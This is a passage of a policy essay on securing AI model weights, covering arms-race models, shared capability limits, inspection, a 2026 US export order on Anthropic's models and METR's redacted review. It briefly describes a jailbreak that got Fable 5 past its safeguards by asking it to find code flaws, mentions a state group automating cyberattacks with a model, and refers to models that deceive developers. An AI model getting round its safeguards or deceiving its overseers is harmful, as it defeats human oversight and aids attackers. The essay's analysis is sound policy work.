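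The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a political bargain instead. Leading companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, and they would get it if they committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This offers something to supporters of both security and openness. But a company that has promised a release date has a reason to want its model to pass, so the evaluators would have to be free to delay a release without the company losing its legal protection.

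Technical work may also reduce the conflict between securing weights and releasing them openly. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, as a possible way to make open models safer. If developers could publish a model's useful abilities while withholding its dangerous ones, far fewer releases would cause disputes. Regulators should not rely on such a separation until someone shows that it survives determined attempts to undo it.

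### Whether the agreement on theft survives

None of these proposals weakens the duty to protect unreleased weights. Pre-release tests and tiered release both depend on that protection, because a developer cannot test a model before publication if a thief has already published it. Support for open release has not led companies to oppose the duty. Of the seven companies that promised the White House in 2023 to protect unreleased weights, five signed the July 2026 letter: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

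These companies agree that nobody else should decide to release their weights, but they do not agree that the government should ever stop a company from releasing its own. A security requirement limited to unreleased weights guards against release by others and leaves that choice with the company, which helps explain why supporters and opponents of open models can both accept it. It also comes closer to passing the no-regret test, since it preserves the benefits of openness if the fears about misuse or misalignment prove exaggerated.

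That wording leaves a gap in protection, because a company might spend heavily to keep a dangerous model from criminals and then lawfully publish it the following month. Closing the gap requires a rule about release, which not all supporters of weight security will back. Legislators who want to keep the agreement on theft would do better to put such a rule in a separate bill, so that the security requirements for closed models can still pass if the release rule fails.

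## Whether securing weights slows or speeds a race

A security law that doesn't restrict open release still changes what rivals can expect from each other. In a race, developers or states give up caution for speed because they fear a rival will get there first. Securing weights could reduce that fear, since nobody could overtake a careful developer by stealing its model. It could also intensify the race, because the winner wouldn't lose its advantage to theft.

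### Why security can make winning worth more

Suppose two states compete to build a decisive model, and the loser then tries to steal it. If the theft fails, the winner's payoff is W and the loser's is L. If it succeeds, which has probability p, the two sides end up level and each gets S. The winner's expected payoff is then (1 − p)W + pS and the loser's is (1 − p)L + pS, so the expected gap between winning and losing is (1 − p)(W − L).

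Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, but the loser has an 80% chance of stealing the winner's weights and gaining the full 100 anyway. Losing is then worth 80 on average, only 20 less than winning. Security that cuts the chance of theft to 20% widens that gap to 80. Each side then has four times as much at stake, and more reason to skip a safety test that would delay it by a month.

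*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument by comparing two extremes. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain profit or military advantage from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate all the others, so every company and country would have a huge incentive to invest. The post deliberately ignores misuse and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly worry about misuse.

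The formula exaggerates the effect because theft rarely makes the two sides equal, since a thief gets the weights but not the chips to run them on. If a successful theft closes only a fraction k of the gap, the stake becomes (1 − pk)(W − L). With W − L = 100 and k = 0.5, cutting p from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the stake by half, from 60 to 90, instead of quadrupling it. Effective chip controls lower k, which reduces how much weight security adds to the stake.

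*Hot Take* also raises a puzzle about its own argument. If states can already steal the leading models, investors should expect theft to wipe out their returns, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The most likely explanation is that a government that steals a model does not take its customers. An intelligence service running a secret copy of a chatbot has no reason to sell subscriptions. State theft therefore does little to reduce the commercial rewards of being first, and preventing it should do little to make companies race harder for customers. The incentive argument applies mainly to governments that want military or political power from AI, and to companies to the extent that governments pay or pressure them.

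### When a rival cannot see what you have

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has argued that security could also speed up a race by limiting what rivals know about each other's models. A state that suspects its rival has a decisive model, but can neither steal nor examine it, may assume the worst and move faster. Habryka guessed that the most stable arrangement might be one in which the major powers could all use each other's models. He was not confident in this guess, and said he did not know whether better security would make a race better or worse overall.

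He compared the problem to counting nuclear warheads. Suppose two states are equally far along, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a disaster, each invests more to be safe. Each then notices the other's extra investment and invests still more. With an accurate count, both would know they were level and could stop.

The forum user tlevin pointed out where the comparison with nuclear warheads fails. A state that steals a rival's model to see how good it is then has the model, whereas an inspector who counts a rival's warheads doesn't acquire any. Unlike a warhead, a model can also help build its successor. And extra warheads add almost nothing once a state has several thousand, but a state that stopped improving its AI could still fall dangerously behind.

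Habryka's argument is therefore a better case for letting rivals learn more about each other's models than for letting them steal the weights. A spy who copies a company's test results learns how capable its model is without taking the weights. Habryka agreed that limited access to a rival's model could provide much of the same reassurance. But he doubted that a state could ever be sure it was testing the rival's strongest model, or that the rival had not weakened the model for the test.

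### The months a theft takes away

tlevin thought the greater danger was a theft that left the leader no time to be careful. In his example, the leader, a company or country, has an AI agent that can do 90% of AI research. At full speed, it needs about four months to build a better agent and another four to build something close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power. If the rival steals the agent, the leader cannot rule out that the rival will finish in five months. Without the theft, the rival needs at least 12 months to build an equivalent agent, and so at least 17 months to finish.

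The leader needs eight months to finish, and its slack is the time left between then and the rival's earliest finish. After a theft, the rival could finish in five months, three months before the leader, so the leader might lose even at full speed. Without a theft, the rival needs at least 17 months. That gives the leader nine months of slack, so it could spend more than half of the available time on safety work or negotiation.

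All of these figures are guesses, and the five months look like a mistake, because they seem to be the shortest time the rival might need for only one of the two steps it has to complete. The table corrects this and then varies the other assumptions one at a time, except in the last row, which replaces the worst cases with middle estimates.

| Assumption | Rival's earliest finish after theft | Rival's earliest finish without theft | Leader's slack after theft | Leader's slack without theft |
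|---|---|---|---|---|
| tlevin's figures | 5 months | 17 months | −3 | 9 |
| Rival needs 5 months for each of the two steps | 10 | 22 | 2 | 14 |
| Leader needs 12 months, not 8 | 5 | 17 | −7 | 5 |
| Rival can match the agent unaided in 7 months, not 12 | 5 | 12 | −3 | 4 |
| Middle estimates: 20 months a step, 18 to match the agent | 40 | 58 | 32 | 50 |

In every row, theft reduces the leader's slack by exactly the time the rival would have needed to match the agent by itself. The loss is most harmful when it turns positive slack negative, because a leader that could have waited now has to hurry. On the middle estimates, the leader has years to spare with or without a theft. But the leader cannot know in advance which row describes its situation, and a frightened government would probably plan for the worst ones.

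Computing power matters at least as much as the theft. If progress depended only on chips, a thief with a fifth of the leader's chips would take five times as long to complete the same steps. The leader could then put up to 80% of its chips into safety work and still finish no later than the thief. So tlevin's worry applies only if the leader is unsure how many chips its rival has or how well the rival uses them. Someone who trusts chip controls has less reason to fear that a single theft will start a sprint.

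The example also assumes that a leader with nine spare months would use them for safety, though it might use them to get further ahead. In tlevin's view, a leader would face enormous pressure to be careful if the world learned about the situation almost as it happened, and he worried much more about a project that tried to gain power in secret. There is little evidence on how a leader would behave, since OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 came only after a serious incident.

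### Security that arrives too late

Another participant in the same discussion thought the debate should be about when strong security arrives rather than whether it does, since it will probably come at some point. He imagined a company with weak security that builds a model for commercial reasons and finds that it speeds up AI research tenfold. China steals it immediately, and soon afterwards the US government locks the company down. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster too, and the United States has to race to stay ahead. If the security had been ready earlier, it would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

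This order of events is the worst one under the incentive formula as well. Combining the two sets of invented numbers gives:

| When security arrives | Leader's slack | Stake in the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 9 months | 80 |
| After the theft | −3 months | 80 |
| Never | −3 months | 20 |

A half-hearted programme that secures weights just after they become worth stealing could do more harm than either a serious programme or none. Securing weights that late gives both sides a reason to race and leaves the leader no time to slow down. Early security also keeps the stakes high, but it gives the leader room to slow down. A race without security is arguably calmer than one with late security, because winning is worth less.

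Habryka replied that he did not expect the lockdown to work. He argued that almost nothing built on modern computers is safe from a determined state, and that systems that thousands of people use over the internet strongly favour the attacker. If he is right, security will neither raise the stakes much nor protect the lead.

A company that neglects security might also have to stop work to install it, which would slow the race. The advocate of early security doubted that this pause would happen, especially if progress was fast. He also thought it would come at the wrong time, because a pause is most useful once a developer has a model that can help with safety research. This supports the SL5 Task Force's approach of preparing early and switching on the full restrictions later.

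### What formal models of races leave out

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races for dangerous technologies. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes what is probably the best-known model for AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Giving up safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins. Risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about their own and each other's abilities.

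That result appears to contradict Habryka, but it depends on when the teams choose. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that this race is static, so teams cannot observe a rival and respond to it. No team can slow down after seeing another slow down, which is what an inspection is supposed to make possible.

In their own model, two firms respond to each other. Each advances until it decides to stop for good, and the danger grows with the technology of whichever is ahead. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage growth in profits from progress exceeds the chance of a disaster that would end them. If progress would raise profits by 30% a year and the chance of disaster is 10% a year, it continues. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time these two rates are equal, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. When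 firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster becomes certain.

Whether firms slow down depends on how much they trust each other, as well as on how quickly they learn what the other is doing. If each firm believes its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both race until disaster, however rational they are. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can backfire for a while, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Clark (2026) concludes in *Import AI 468* that any slowdown will need shared information and tools to check it, as nuclear arms control did.

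*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper, models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a constant speed. Suppose that speed is half the firms' maximum, and that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year. Slowing to match safety research would reduce that growth to 10%. Both firms would still do better by slowing down if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 10% a year. Even so, each may race because it expects the other to. The slower pace is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until release, since a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

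Neither of these papers includes theft, but it is easy to add to the second, in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the rival instantly copied every advance, pushing ahead would raise the leader's profits at a rate of only α − β. With α at 50% a year and β at 30%, perfect security would raise the reward for pushing ahead from 20% to 50% a year. This is the incentive argument again, in a model that was not designed to test it.

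However, both models assume that danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a second owner of the same AI model adds no risk, no matter how careless it is. The misalignment-focused camp fears careless thieves more than almost anything else about theft, so these models leave out its main reason for wanting security. They can help explain why firms race, but they cannot show whether theft makes the world safer.

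*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on international races for risky technologies, models two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, the most powerful version carries an 11% chance of disaster and the weaker one carries a 1% chance.

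Whether a close race is safer than one with a clear leader depends on two numbers. One is enmity, which measures how bad losing is on a scale where a shared disaster counts as 1. The other is the chance that the laggard's existing technology, if used, would end the race through victory or disaster. In this example, if the product of the two is 0.02 or less, both states wait until the technology is safe. If it is somewhat higher, a close race is more dangerous. At still higher values, a close race is safer, because a laggard that hates losing and has a real chance of winning will gamble with technology it barely understands, and letting it catch up makes it more careful.

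The model does not allow for stolen weights, although applying this result to theft seems to favour weak security between bitter enemies. A state in the model catches up by learning, which also makes it safer, and it cannot use a version beyond its own knowledge. Someone who steals weights gets the more powerful technology without that understanding. Risk in the model rises as capability catches up with knowledge, so by the same logic such a thief would be more dangerous than any player in it.

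Stafford and colleagues also consider what would happen if cyberattacks became so effective that great powers could keep no secrets from each other. They expect equally advanced enemies to take fewer risks than they would if one were behind. But laggards that had been harmless would become dangerous, and a state with a temporary advantage would have an incentive to exploit it quickly. For example, a government that expects spies to steal its best model within a month may decide to use it before then.

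### Knowledge that leaks anyway

Rivals can learn from a leader without obtaining its weights. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors could put their effort into a target they knew was reachable. Security can't hide that kind of information once a product is on sale.

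These leaks lower the stakes however well the weights are secured. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of catching up through distillation, hiring or published research, independent of theft. The stake is then (1 − p) × 0.4 × (W − L). Security that cuts p from 0.8 to 0.2 still raises the stake, but from 8 to 32 instead of from 20 to 80.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies leak slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, huge investment and skills that are hard to write down. If a lead in AI came to depend mainly on chips and power stations, it would last longer and the incentive argument would become stronger.

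They also warn that each side's investment looks aggressive to the other, which can create the race that both say they are responding to. Weight security is less provocative than most investment because it doesn't directly threaten anyone. Yet a rival could reasonably wonder what the security is protecting, especially if the government that required it also talks about winning.

### Do shared limits need secure weights?

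By late 2026, leaders of several AI companies were asking for a slower race. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as people became more capable and confidence in safety, security and alignment grew.

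OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested measuring progress towards such limits by pretraining loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and offered to collaborate, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

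Any such limit binds only those who accept it. Suppose five companies stop at an agreed level and an outsider steals one of their models. The outsider can start from that level and go further, so the companies would have to either let it pass them or abandon the limit. If each company has a 10% chance of losing its best model in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A shared limit therefore needs good security against outsiders, and how long it can last depends largely on the least secure company.

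Theft between signatories would do less harm, because a company that stole another's model would still have to stop at the same level. However, the other signatories would trust it less.

A counterargument is that a rival that depends on the leader's models slows down when the leader does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How to pace the US frontier* in favour of American limits that China has not agreed to. Chinese companies would have worse American models to distil or steal, and worse algorithms to steal. Tight security would weaken this effect by making Chinese progress more independent of American progress. But it would also leave Chinese companies further behind when the slowdown began, which matters more if the slowdown lasts only a few months.

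Security could also make an international deal harder to reach. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. If both countries froze their models at their current level and nobody could steal anything, China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

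A ceiling like the one Altman and Brockman propose avoids some of this problem, because a country that is behind can keep working until it reaches the ceiling. If the leader waited there, a country seven months behind would catch up in about seven months without stealing anything. American officials who value the lead for its own sake would dislike that outcome, but China probably wouldn't agree to a ceiling without it.

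### Checking a rival without copying its model

A limit also has to be checkable. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. She proposes a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

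Inspectors can do most of their work without a copy of the weights. They need to know how capable the best model is, how quickly it is improving and what the company is doing with its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles Amodei wants in legislation, along with a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

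Embedded evaluators can make weights less secure, since each one is another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten. The SL5 design reduces this risk because evaluators could test the model from outside the enclave that holds its weights.

Evaluators also have to find every model worth testing, and a company or state that wanted to cheat would not show them its best one. Tracking chips would partly solve this, because a large training run needs many of them. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. That is only 3% of the chips in a country with a million of them. Inspectors who could account for 95% of the chips would have a good chance of catching a run ten times that size but could miss this one. As training methods improve, inspectors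 have to account for a larger share of the chips.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) covers ways for states to check on each other's AI development both with and without an agreement. Spying is the obvious way to check without one, and weight security could unintentionally obstruct it. The measures that stop a spy from copying a model also make it harder to find out that a rival has no secret model. This could be dangerous during a race, because each side would lose a source of reassurance that didn't depend on negotiation.

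Secrecy about methods causes more trouble for inspectors than secrecy about weights, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. That compromise is reasonable for readers who trust METR, but a Chinese official deciding whether to halt a national project would have little reason to accept an American evaluator's word about evidence that an American company had removed. Verification between rivals would need inspectors both sides accept, or technical checks that prove a claim without exposing the secret behind it.

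Clark reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended both extending America's lead and developing verification technology. The two aims are compatible if the technology comes early enough that rivals can verify how America is using its lead and don't have to guess.

### When each side is right

Security is most likely to speed up a race when governments are the main competitors and expect a lasting victory, when the race is close, and when neither side can tell what the other has. A leader only a few weeks ahead has no room to slow down, so security makes winning more valuable without giving the leader more time. The effect would be worst if the risk of theft had been deterring a government from a large project that it then pursued once weights were secure.

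Security is most likely to slow a race when the leader is many months ahead and would use some of that time for caution, and when the likely thief has enough chips to advance quickly with a stolen model. It also has to be in place before the decisive model exists. The case that security slows a race is much stronger if there is a shared limit, because a leader that has promised to stop at a certain level cannot use its protected lead to get even further ahead.

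Present conditions favour securing weights, though not overwhelmingly. Companies compete mainly for customers, and theft by states has little effect on that competition. Chinese models trail by an estimated seven months, so a theft could still reduce the leader's advantage. Protection at SL3 or SL4 is unlikely to change any government's view of how much winning matters, since a determined state could still hope to steal the weights. SL5 could change that view if it worked and the protected model could automate AI research. Rivals might then conclude that they were about to lose permanently and had no way to check.

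A requirement for SL5 should therefore come with a plan for inspection, since the same building work could serve both security and inspection. An enclave with a fixed number of chips, a single guarded exit for data and tamper-proof logs is easier to inspect than a commercial data centre, provided its designers plan for inspectors' access. Adding that access later could mean letting foreigners alter a highly secret building, which few governments would allow.

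## What changes when security is presented as a way to win

A locked data centre works the same way whatever reason a government gives for building it, but the reason matters when an official decides a case the rules don't settle, such as whether a British researcher may use the model inside. An official worried about misuse will ask what the researcher wants to do with the model, while one who wants the United States to win may consider only the researcher's nationality.

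Presenting security as a way to win can affect whom a policy shuts out, what it keeps secret, how the protected lead is used, and which other safety rules officials give up. Most of the evidence comes from two episodes in 2026. In one, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models. In the other, Anthropic let outsiders study its research and then withheld most of their best evidence from the public.

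### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for risky requests. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern.

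The order concerned foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the new letter also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time".

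On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### How a tool against diversion came to control access

Export controls are often meant to prevent diversion, in which goods sold to an acceptable buyer end up with someone else, such as a hostile army. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds he gave. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence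 users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Model weights fit the export control system fairly well. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving a foreign employee access to the weights would probably count.

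Ordinary use of a hosted model is much harder to describe as an export, because a customer who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

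Lutnick's letter went well beyond earlier practice. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered weights, but the letter covered whole models, and in it Lutnick treated access to them as an export. He also used a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict every foreign national.

The Commerce Department could argue that access amounts to a transfer because customers can distil a model from its answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument would probably fail. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so the risk is a good reason to watch for suspicious accounts but a poor reason to block a single question from a Canadian.

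An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later but still claims the power to impose them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing what could happen to companies that don't follow the officially voluntary sharing scheme in Executive Order 14409.

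The dispute was mainly about a suspected weakness in how the model responded to authorized users, not about weight theft. Anthropic could have protected its weights perfectly and still faced the same order.

### The dispute over motive

A jailbreak reportedly triggered the order. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to Axios, the administration says Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning.

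Anthropic thought the problem was minor. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company warned that holding every developer to the same standard would halt almost all new releases, because none can yet prevent every jailbreak.

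Some critics suspected political reasons for the controls. Anthropic had recently fought the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had designated the company a "supply chain risk". When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune. That could mean security against foreign attackers or something much broader.

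Kessler denied that the order was a response to pressure from Amazon. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners because the government had asked it to. This is evidence that the government was not only punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after launching.

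Outsiders would need to see the government's evaluation to judge whether the risk justified the order. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked for the technical evidence. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the restriction. Kessler later said an "is informed" letter does not require the interagency process used for licence applications. That may be correct, but the members had also asked about a separate interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 law.

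### Who is shut out

Nationality is a crude measure of the risk that someone will misuse a model. The order treated a bank's security team in Canada the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Axios reports that losing the two models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. This is a serious problem for the misuse-focused camp, which wants defenders to find flaws before criminals do.

The order could also have obstructed safety work. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with Britain's AISI before the launch, but under the order British testers would have needed a licence to use the model again. Any foreign employees at Anthropic who were trying to fix the weakness that had worried the government would have needed one too.

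*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that restricting access to American models will encourage other governments to build their own or rely on Chinese open ones. It notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. This is a problem for the national-security camp too, since a policy meant to protect America's lead could reduce American influence.

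There is still little evidence for that effect. Britain and the European Union had announced plans for more independent AI by the time RUSI published its commentary, but governments take much longer than a few days to prepare such plans. The order probably strengthened an existing argument rather than creating it. Building a competitive model is also expensive, and RUSI doubts that these efforts will bring full independence.

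### Fewer people decide

RUSI's broader criticism is about securitisation, which in security studies means treating an issue as so grave a threat that normal political debate no longer applies. A small group can then make decisions that would otherwise have to be justified publicly. Under Executive Order 14409, for instance, a classified test determines which models the sharing scheme covers. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in a published law.

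This arrangement can help companies as well as hurt them. RUSI argues that early government access and "trusted partner" status may be commercially valuable, and that companies negotiating separately are easier for a government to pressure. Under the list of 26 June, more than 100 institutions got a powerful model while their competitors waited. A published standard would at least show the others how to qualify.

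*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, makes a similar argument about power and adds that access restrictions draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. The center expects open models to match Mythos within a year, after which restricting access to it would achieve little. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

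That concession matters because restrictions and repairs can work together. If open models will have the same abilities in nine months, organisations can use those nine months to fix their software. Stimson's objection is strongest when a government restricts access but doesn't pay for the repairs. The objection is also about limits on who may use a model, so most of it doesn't apply to stopping thieves from copying the weights.

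The government can reasonably defend its concern, if not its methods. Mayer Brown says the models' reported offensive abilities give a factual basis to the fear of foreign military intelligence. RUSI itself mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. The group did not need to steal weights, so guarding only the weights would not stop this kind of attack. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

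### What gets traded away

A government that sees AI mainly as a contest may spend more on keeping technology from rivals than on making its own country harder to attack. In 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sought to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Stimson reports that the administration also proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. The cut is almost four times the size of the increase. Nobody has shown that one would fund the other, but together they would leave the misuse-focused camp with stronger export controls and weaker defences against cyberattacks.

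Safety rules can also be traded away. The Senate draft discussed in September would have overridden state AI laws, including the duty to secure unreleased weights. Its supporters can argue that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules while they compete with China. If the federal replacement protected weights but dropped the duty to report models that deceive their developers, the misalignment-focused camp would lose one of the provisions it most needs, while the national-security camp would lose little.

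When a Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Someone with this view can strongly support guarding weights and still regard safety testing as a burden.

### What METR saw and what the public saw

A company that wants to protect its lead has reason to hide its weights and also evidence of how quickly its AI is improving and why, since that evidence could help a competitor catch up. The misalignment-focused camp needs the same evidence to judge whether AI is starting to improve itself faster than people can supervise it.

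Anthropic and METR faced this conflict in the autumn of 2026. METR worked on its assessment for eleven weeks from 12 August, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

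The data included scores for models Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to use those models itself. So the later dispute over secrecy did not arise from any risk to the weights.

METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, which could have been anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

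Because so much was uncertain, readers especially needed the evidence Anthropic had redacted. METR said the company had the right to remove any non-public information, and that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

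Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. A company trying to win would want to keep useful methods from its competitors, but so would a company that feared a faster race. The public can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more, and the effect on outside scrutiny is the same either way.

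METR's access was still valuable because it revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that the public could not otherwise have seen. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

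Secrecy had caused much less trouble earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies withheld information important to its conclusions. That report examined the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies, whereas the autumn study examined the speed of research, which competitors would very much like to know. As AI does more of the research, evidence about safety will increasingly reveal competitive advantage too.

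Legislators, like the public, have been unable to see the unredacted report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company's British office, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

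Stimson describes a smaller example in which a company's secrecy directly affected its customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent requests that looked risky to an older, weaker model and told the users. It also sent requests that looked like attempts at distillation to the weaker model, but without telling the users. A silent switch makes the defence harder for a competitor to work around, but it also means that an honest researcher could publish results about the wrong model. Two days after the launch, Anthropic responded to complaints by apologising and making the switch visible.

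### What the protected lead is for

Two governments could protect the same seven-month lead and use it differently. One might spend two months testing each new model before letting it do any research, and still be five months ahead. The other might start on the next model immediately. Both would reduce theft, but only the first would do the extra safety work that the misalignment-focused camp wants from a lead.

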